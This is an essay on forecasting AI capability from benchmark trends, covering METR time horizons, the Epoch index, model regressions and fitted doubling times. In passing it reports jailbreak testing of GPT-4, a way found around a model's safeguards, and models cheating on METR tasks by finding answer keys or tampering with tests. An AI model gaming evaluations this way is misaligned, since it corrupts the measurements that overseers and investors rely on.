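# Extrapolating AI capability trends for investment and risk decisions

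## The claim and the two conclusions drawn from it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text and computer code have improved a great deal since the early 2020s, and many decisions now depend on how much better they will get, and how soon. Companies are building data centres for models that do not exist yet. Safety researchers, some of them at the same companies, want safeguards in place before those models arrive. Both groups extrapolate by fitting a pattern to past results and extending it to future dates. In conversation, people often reduce this extrapolation to the claim that today's AI is the worst it will ever be. More precisely, the claim is that current AI systems are the least capable that people will use from now on.

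People who say this usually mean frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or training, and says the boundary moves as the technology advances. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Training a model and running it for users both take compute, or computing capacity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people often count training compute in floating-point operations, which are the individual arithmetic steps a chip carries out.

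### The claim in use

On 24 April 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke to a student seminar at Stanford University. The interviewer asked whether the company's finances concerned him. According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024), Altman replied that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, was "mildly embarrassing at best" and that GPT-4, then the company's leading model, was the dumbest model his listeners would ever have to use again. He said he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, so long as it could pay its bills and would eventually create far more value for society than it spent.

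Altman's remark about GPT-4 was therefore part of a defence of spending, but he drew the cautious conclusion in the same answer. He said that OpenAI released imperfect products early to give institutions time to react, because "AI and surprise don't go well together". If much better systems are coming, one should both pay for them and prepare for them.

*The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* is a January 2026 debate among Burry, Clark and colleagues about whether the spending on AI was a historic misallocation of capital. The moderator, the writer Patrick McKenzie, called present AI "the floor, not the ceiling". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, agreed. He said that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, often tells policymakers "This is the worst it will ever be!" and that they find the importance of this hard to grasp.

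The participants drew different conclusions from this idea. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that if a single chip could run the most productive human minds, the world would be investing far too little. Clark worried most about an AI system that could build its own successor, which could speed up development and make it harder for people to understand. He wanted policymakers to demand that AI companies be transparent about progress toward such a system, and to have trusted outsiders test for it.

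Firms that buy AI also hear a version of the claim. In June 2024, the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2024) published advice from management professor Ethan Mollick, including the rule "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use". Big Think presents the same rule to a general audience and describes continued improvement as the exciting part, or the scary one for pessimists.

### Four statements in one sentence

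It is hard to quarrel with the slogan, and that ought to arouse some suspicion, given how much people want to rest on it. It runs together at least four statements:

1. The capability that exists today will not be lost.
2. Capability will go on improving.
3. It will go on improving at the recent rate.
4. The improvement will raise profits or, in the version that worries safety researchers, harms.

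Altman made most of these claims in one sitting. His statement that nobody would have to go back to something worse than GPT-4 is mainly a claim about AI capability not declining. The Decoder reported that he also forecast large, continued improvement, predicting that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4 and GPT-6 a lot smarter again, and saying that "we are not near the top of this curve". The claim that the value would justify the spending is a further forecast, about economics.

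The claim that present capability will not be lost is almost certainly true, because the best score any model has achieved so far cannot fall. A new model either raises that record or leaves it unchanged. This would be true even if no model ever improved again.

A record in a book is of little use unless the models themselves survive. They can survive because a trained model is a file. Training sets the values of a very large number of parameters, called weights, and anyone with the weights, the accompanying software and suitable chips can run the model again. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such open-weight models, notes that nobody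 can recall them after release. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, likewise says that the developer effectively loses control over how people use them. This is a safety problem, but it also makes the models very unlikely to be lost.

Anthropic's promise covers storage but not public access, and it could lapse if the company fails. Still, the world seems unlikely to lose the capability it has now, because that would require the disappearance of either a great many copies held by many different parties or the chips to run them.

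### How a service gets worse anyway

The best model available to a particular user can get worse from one day to the next, because it depends on which models that user can access, at what prices, and how the provider has configured them.

The best-known study of such a decline, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. One test was to classify 1,000 whole numbers, half of them prime, as prime or composite. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, close to chance, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, which the June version of GPT-4 no longer followed. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, and it labelled nearly every number composite.

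The results on computer code are more instructive. In March, 52% of GPT-4's programs ran and passed their tests as delivered; in June, only 10% did. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. The model was writing better code, but software that fed its answers straight into another program no longer worked.

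*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, explains such results by separating capability from behaviour. A model gets its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then regularly make cheaper adjustments, which affect which capabilities it displays in response to a given prompt. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could tell the two apart.

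The revised study tested both primes and composites and still found the drop, but this may not refute the critics. The critics had removed every composite with a factor below 30, whereas the revised study drew its composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about four in five of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March model could have recognised these easy composites without being able to test for primes in general. The critics did grant that a change in behaviour could cause users much the same trouble as a loss of capability. OpenAI offered dated snapshots of its models, but kept each for only a few months.

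Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers still update models without changing their names. The paper cites a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A provider can also make a product worse without changing the model. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long waits had made the program look frozen. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the tool discard its earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions. On 16 April, it added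 an instruction to keep answers short, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop as a result. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. They did not affect customers whose own software called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

Developers also retire older models. Anthropic says it has to do so because the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with their number. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it in its API. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, but some paying customers had preferred its warmth and conversational style to those of its successors. They did not all consider the replacement better, and no benchmark score settles the question, because "worst" presupposes a single scale that users do not share. James Zou, one of the three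 researchers behind the 2023 study, told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether a model is getting better or worse.

The most abrupt case so far came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the model's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Willison (2026), a software developer, was sending the model a greeting every minute to see when access would end. He received a normal reply just before 6.58 p.m. Pacific time. A minute later he received an error message directing him to an older model, Opus 4.8, so for users like him the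 slogan was false that evening.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, with a stricter filter that blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic planned to restrict access by price a week later, by removing the model from its subscriptions and charging for it by use, but postponed the change after an online backlash (Android Authority, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, 2026). The company eventually kept the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the original plan to worries about limited compute.

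These episodes lasted weeks, and in most of them users could switch to something nearly as good, so they only slightly weaken the claim as a statement about what humanity can do. But a firm that has built a product on one named model has good reason to ask what happens if that model changes or becomes unavailable.

### The statements that need evidence of their own

The record for the best model cannot fall, so the slogan would be true even if the record never rose again. Whether capability keeps improving is therefore a factual question about research, money, chips and data, and Clark seems to treat it as one. When asked what would surprise him in 2026, he said it would be if "scaling hits a wall", meaning that training on more data with more compute stops producing better models. He did not expect this, but it could happen, and present AI would still be the worst anyone would ever have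 to use.

The claim about pace is more demanding, since small differences in a growth rate build up quickly. A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time, so its growth can be described by a doubling time. If the doubling time is *d* months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. Patel said that the length of self-contained coding task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, doubles every four to seven months. Over two years, a four-month doubling time gives growth by a factor of 64, while a seven-month doubling time gives a factor of about 11. Someone who planned for the faster rate and got the slower one would still have seen rapid progress, but would have overestimated it by a factor of about six.

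A better model may bring in more revenue and still lose money. Companies' spending on AI is largely capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Public revenue figures are often run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it never takes in that much in a year. The run rate also leaves out costs. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the American mortgage crisis of 2008, doubts that AI capex will earn back more than it costs.

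Harm does not simply follow capability either. Chen and colleagues put 100 sensitive questions to GPT-4 inside a popular "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The March version answered 78% of them directly and the June version 31%, while the code it wrote improved over the same period. So a developer can make a model safer against a known attack within three months. One attack on one model is too little evidence to infer that safeguards generally keep up, but it does show that a forecast of harm needs premises about safeguards and about who is using the systems and for what, as well as about capability.

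Suppose, using invented figures, that an investor is 99% sure that present capability will survive and, given that, 95% sure that it will improve. If it improves, she sees a 60% chance that the recent rate will continue, and if it does, a 50% chance that this rate will produce enough profit to justify today's spending. The chance of all four is about 28%, so she could be almost certain of the slogan and still think this route to a return will probably fail. AI companies might also earn good profits from slower progress, or from finding more uses for the models they already have. Similarly, a model that never improves can do more damage as more people learn to misuse it. Anyone relying on these other possibilities should argue for them separately.

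### Who has to decide

Investors decide whether to fund the build-out, and at what price. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that respondents to Bank of America's survey of fund managers were saying, for the first time in the survey's history, that companies were overinvesting and should cut capex. This view is compatible with the claim that AI will keep getting better, because a fund manager can fully accept that claim and still think the shares are too expensive.

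AI companies, and the large technology firms that supply them with compute, must decide how much capacity to order before they know what the next models will do or what customers will pay. According to Burry, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said he had slowed some building because he did not want to be left with years of depreciation on a single generation of chips. The worry is that chips will improve so fast that the ones a company already owns lose their value early.

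Firms that buy AI face smaller stakes and make choices more often. Mollick's rule is to try again later at whatever AI failed to do this year, which is easy to follow and probably good advice. Rebuilding a department around a capability that does not exist yet is much riskier and depends on the claim about pace. When a buyer decides how far to depend on one provider, the history of changed and suspended services matters more than any trend line.

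Safety teams at AI companies have to judge how early to prepare. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as typically a set of if-then commitments, in which the company promises to apply stated protections if a model reaches a stated level of ability. These commitments work only if the protections are ready when the model reaches that level, so the team needs to estimate when that will happen. Predicting too late a date is worse than predicting one that is too early.

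Governments face the same problem, but their tools work more slowly. They can require disclosure and testing, as Clark urged, or restrict a model outright, and some people want them to slow development. The US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its public release, in response to a report about the model. The order also cut off domestic users, who were not its target.

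## Choosing a measure of capability

A forecast of AI capability requires a numerical measure. The trend describes only that measure, so much of the debate over where AI is heading is about which measure to use.

The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs. Patel said it doubles every four to seven months. The chart that tracks it comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley with about 30 staff, and is based on only a couple of hundred tasks, most of them in software. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, researchers and Wall Street investors both study the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off, and some people say the chart is holding up the global stock market.

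### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR begins by paying skilled people to do the tasks and timing them. The human time for a task is the average over the attempts that succeeded, or an estimate where nobody succeeded. METR then gives the same tasks to a model and records whether each attempt passes. Finally, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards 0% as the tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

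P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, and *k* sets how steeply success falls. The fit picks the values of *h* and *k* that best match the recorded passes and failures. When *t* equals *h* the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. In terms of logarithms, the log of the odds of success equals *k* × (ln *h* − ln *t*), which means that every doubling of task length costs the model the same amount.

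For a hypothetical model with *h* = 4 hours and *k* = 1, the odds of success on a task are 4 hours divided by the task's length.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 36 hours | 1 to 9 | 10% |

This model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Real models often show a wider gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first results for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two values imply a *k* of about 0.58. The same curve gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. The far end of a fitted curve is a poor guide to real reliability, so the last figure shouldn't be taken seriously,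 but it shows how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, after METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about 16 hours at 50%, caused alarm online. He argues that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, which a chart requiring only 50% success does not address. He is right if the question is whether a firm can leave a model to work unattended. For someone worried about misuse, however, 50% may be too strict, because an attacker who can try a hundred times and loses nothing by failing can succeed with a method that works one time in ten. In the invented example, someone worried about misuse should look at 36-hour tasks.

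A four-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks like METR's that would take the people METR timed about four hours. It does not mean that the model works for four hours, or that it can do half of everything a person does in four hours.

The people who supplied METR's human times are a weak point. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them an exceedingly small and biased sample drawn from the researchers' own peers. To test how much this matters, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individuals would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed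 by less than 10% in every variation.

If the people METR timed were all twice as slow as they should have been, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the proportional growth from one model to the next would stay the same. An error that varies with task length could distort that growth. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make the long tasks, and therefore the newest models' horizons, look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

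METR's curve also assumes that going from tasks that take humans 3 minutes to tasks that take 30 is the same size of step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both multiply the time by ten. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes and climbed fairly steadily elsewhere, so the first tenfold step was much easier than the second. A model could therefore cross that range quickly without much change in ability, which would look to a forecaster like a burst of progress.

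### Comparing models that took different tests

METR has tested only some models, and on one kind of work. Other benchmarks cover far more ground, but most can't usefully compare models of very different ability. A 2020 model would fail nearly all research-level mathematics problems, and a 2026 model would correctly answer nearly all the easy reading questions that earlier models got wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tries to get round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates one score per model from results on many benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a joint project with researchers at Google DeepMind, which funded it.

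They give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope reflects how widely the questions on one benchmark vary in difficulty. A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that come closest to all the known scores at once. In the 2025 paper there were 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the researchers left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

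Suppose model A took only an easy test and scored 50%, while model B took only a hard test and scored 73%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's capability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and equal to the hard test's, so the hard test is two units harder. Model A's capability equals the easy test's difficulty, and model B's is one unit above the hard test's, so B is three units above A. The real calculation uses hundreds of overlapping results and also estimates the slopes.

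The units in that example are arbitrary. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by ten, adding 100 to each, and dividing every slope by ten would leave the formula's predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore had to fix the scale, which they did by setting the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The 66% difference between them depends on the choice of zero, so it doesn't show how much more capable GPT-5 is. Epoch uses a different scale for the published index.

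Comparisons of differences do still hold after a change of scale, so Ho and colleagues can say that OpenAI's o1-mini stood about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Even this depends on the assumed S-shape, and it doesn't imply that the two halves were equally useful. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, explains the general problem well through a comparison with temperature. One more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter. No measure of AI capability has that property, so a trend that is straight on one chart could bend on another, and no fact about the models determines which chart is right.

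Translating the index into hours gives it some meaning. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their capability scores to the logarithm of METR's horizons, using about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect prediction). Their formula puts GPT-4 at just under 4 minutes and GPT-5 at about 3 hours, close to METR's own values, though the formula was itself fitted to METR's data. Individual benchmarks usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 with enough data. SWE-bench Verified, whose programming problems should resemble METR's tasks, predicted the horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every model would have.

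A single score also hides specialisation. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than their overall capability predicted. They did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models did better. A company choosing a programming tool would therefore miss relevant information if it consulted only the index. The index is better suited to its original purpose, which was to track the frontier over many years using tests that were each useful for only a few years.

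### How the measurements break down

Individual tests are useful for only a few years because they saturate. Once the best models solve nearly everything on a benchmark, their scores no longer distinguish them, and the curve flattens even if the models keep improving. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it cannot to bracket its ability. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do.

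In January, METR (2026) released a revised task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and METR estimated its 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned against taking the figure literally. The suite still had few long tasks, and their human completion times were more often guesses than those of shorter tasks. Her colleague David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

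A handful of tasks can greatly change a leading model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, written when Opus 4.5 held the record, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models. If a model passed 7 of 14 four-hour tasks, and those tasks alone determined its horizon, the horizon would be four hours. Two more passes would raise the odds of success from 1 to 1.8, and the horizon to 7.2 hours at *k* = 1, or about 11 hours at the shallower slope implied by the Opus 4.5 results. The other tasks in the suite reduce this effect, but they do so less as a model approaches the top of the suite.

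The same critique points out that a developer could exploit this. Many of the important tasks involve cybersecurity or training machine-learning models, so a company could collect similar problems, train on them and rise sharply on the chart. Its model would have improved at those kinds of tasks, but the chart would suggest a much broader advance.

Saturation looks less severe at higher success rates. Marcus noted that Mythos had exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% level. METR put the model's 80% horizon at about four hours, well within the range the suite covers. The 80% horizon is therefore the better-measured number for anyone who cares about reliable work, though the 50% horizon gets most of the attention.

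Some test items are broken. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, notes that METR removed flawed tasks as well as adding long ones. A task with a wrong answer key keeps even a perfect model below 100%, which can look like progress slowing down. A test that is too lenient makes scores too high. METR (2025) found that code written by AI agents often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

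Scores also depend on the software around the model, often called a harness or scaffold, which gives the model tools, carries out its commands and manages what it remembers. Many of the results Epoch collected come from outsiders who used different scaffolds for different models, so the scaffolds may explain part of the difference between two scores. METR changed its own evaluation software in the January revision and found that this explained relatively little of the change in its estimates. Marcus suspects that much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters. Customers need not care about the source of the progress, since the product includes the tools, but it matters for forecasts because spending more on larger models will not necessarily bring more improvement of that kind.

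The last problem is cheating, where a model passes without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key or tampering with the test. In June 2026, METR published three 50% horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ because METR used a different treatment of cheating for each one. The largest is about 24 times the smallest, which is a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months.

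No scoring rule for cheated runs is obviously correct. Counting a cheated run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with something it did not do. Leaving it out may overstate the model's ability, because a model may cheat mostly on the tasks that are hardest for it. METR did not regard the June figures as robust. In a February progress report, METR (2026) had said that its staff were working on monitors to detect cheating and on much longer tasks.

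Another response to saturation is to drop the fixed list of tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly tuned record. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. A measure in dollars is attractive to investors, but so far it covers only one contest, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

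### Longer tasks and tests of judgment

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models on abilities that bear on AI research. They concluded that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The evaluation included much longer tasks than METR's first suite, and some that were more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially but that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding.

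Developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well for code and mathematics, because a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to a question such as which line of research to pursue, where success may be ill-defined or take months to show. METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring, so they were the kind of task on which one would expect models to improve fastest.

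Two of the new tests required judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did less well than humans. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 perform "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two findings are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if a design can meet the bar without being useful. The safer conclusion is that models improved over the year from plainly inadequate to near the bar, which is not evidence that they can take over the work of designing evaluations.

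Grades like these are also hard to extrapolate. A forecaster can calculate a doubling time from hours, but not from "clearly below" and "borderline above". Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. For now, forecasters must choose between a precise trend on well-defined tasks and a vague one on the tasks that would matter more.

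### Naam's comparison with real work

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the tidy trend is badly misleading. His evidence is data that AI companies have begun to publish on how often their own agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) succeed at work employees give them. OpenAI released such data in September 2026, and Google DeepMind followed with a similar chart when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI then published a longer and more detailed series in November.

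Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these data to derive 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and for researchers who gave the agents ambiguous or impossible tasks. To compare both figures with the benchmark trend, he converts the newest models' ECI scores into time horizons, because METR has not measured those models. He uses the rule of thumb that five ECI points double the 80% horizon. The resulting horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, is more than 100 times too high. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or the METR trend would predict.

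Naam's article has appealed to people who already doubted the capability charts. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania, who prefers market indicators, uses one of Naam's charts against critics who cite METR and the ECI.

Much of the 33-fold gap may come from whose time was measured. METR timed capable people who were new to the problem. An OpenAI researcher working on familiar code may need far less time, and Naam mentions estimates of up to a tenfold difference. A task that takes three hours by METR's measure might then take 18 minutes at OpenAI. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold. Those could come from messier work, from the conversion through the ECI, or from a stricter definition of success, since OpenAI's figures describe tasks completed without human intervention. But tenfold is the top of the range, and a smaller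 adjustment would leave larger gaps.

METR would not be surprised by some gap between performance on its tasks and on real work, since it describes its tasks as cleaner. Witkin says they leave out interaction with other people or agents, scarce resources, penalties for mistakes, and results that a computer cannot score. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, though people disagree about how to interpret this.

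The claim about growth is harder to assess because the evidence comes only from OpenAI. Google has published data for only one period. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows large gains between March and October. Success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's curve to the two results for each month, with the bands placed at their logarithmic midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October. It doubles roughly every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the agents improved most on the long tasks and the curve became shallower. The same data can therefore support Naam or his opponents, depending on the success rate chosen. These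 are rough estimates, since each curve has only two points and the 80% values lie far outside the bands that produced them. Naam's calculation uses more of the data, but his conclusion about growth also concerns the 80% level.

The pool of tasks may also have changed between March and October. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas researchers at a company choose which tasks to give their agents. As agents get better, people probably trust them with harder and less clearly specified work, which would hold down the measured success rate. Success rates also varied by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports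 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. A shift from one kind of work to another could therefore change the average even if the agents stayed the same.

Naam's point about the level of capability is therefore stronger than his point about its growth. A manager who assumes from a benchmark horizon of nine hours that agents can do a day's work unsupervised will be disappointed, and would do better to keep a record of what agents achieve on the firm's own tasks. Such a record is weak evidence of what agents can do at other firms, or of what a determined attacker could do with the same model.

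## Fitting a trend and projecting it

Once a forecaster has chosen a measure, fitting a trend to it takes a few lines of arithmetic. Time horizons suit this method because they are measured in hours, so it makes sense to ask how long they take to double. But two competent people can start from the same METR table and reach forecasts that differ by a factor of five without either making a mistake.

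### From a list of models to a doubling time

When a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line. The forecaster therefore plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's chart, used this method and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the question is about the frontier, only models that led the field at release belong in the fit.

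Lee lists rounded METR horizons for several leading models, and four of them are enough to show the method. Base-2 logarithms are convenient here because an increase of 1 means the horizon has doubled.

| Model | Months after March 2023 | Horizon (minutes) | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 4 | 2.00 |
| o1 | 21 | 40 | 5.32 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 180 | 7.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 720 | 9.49 |

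The average date is 21.25 months and the average logarithm is 6.08. For each model, multiply its distance from the average date by its distance from the average logarithm, and add up the four products. The total is 144.7. The squared distances from the average date add up to 700.75. Dividing the first total by the second gives a slope of 0.207 doublings a month, so the doubling time *d* is 1/0.207, or 4.8 months. (With natural logarithms, *d* is ln 2 divided by the slope.) To project, choose a starting horizon *H*₀ and calculate

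*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Leaving out Opus 4.6 lengthens the doubling time to 5.5 months, while leaving out GPT-4 instead shortens it to 3.4 months. Real fits use more models, so their estimates change less, but they still depend in the same way on which models are included.

A forecaster also has to choose the starting horizon. METR measured Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but the fitted line passes through 8 hours at the model's release date. Starting from 12 hours assumes that the model was ahead of the trend and that later models will keep the lead, while starting from 8 assumes that METR's estimate was too high by chance or that the lead will fade. Starting from 12 makes every later projection about 50% longer, so each horizon arrives nearly three months earlier.

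Kwa and colleagues' regression had an R² of 0.98. Horizons rose from seconds to hours over the period, and almost any curve that climbs steadily on a logarithmic scale would fit a rise that large well. The high R² shows that the line fits past data, but it is very little help in predicting whether growth will speed up or slow down.

### Three projections from one table

A hindcast gives a forecasting method only the data up to a past date and compares its forecast with what followed. METR's January 2026 release makes a good test. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and fitted three doubling times to data starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024. The fit starting in 2024 gives a doubling time of 88.6 days, or 365/88.6 = 4.12 doublings a year, so the projected horizon after one year is 320 × 2^4.12, or about 5,560 minutes.

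| Data used | Doubling time | Early February 2026 | Late June 2026 | Late November 2026 | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 7 hours | 11 hours | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 8 hours | 17 hours | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 9 hours | 28 hours | 93 hours | February 2027 |

The last column shows when each trend reaches 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Someone who needs a safeguard ready by then has about 15 months from Opus 4.5's release under one trend and 32 months under another.

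The first new result came within weeks, in February. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours was above all three projections, though its confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours contained them all. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours in early 2026, when even the fastest fit projected no more than 14 by the end of March. Cotra had noted that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she already felt that her own month-old forecasts were much too conservative.

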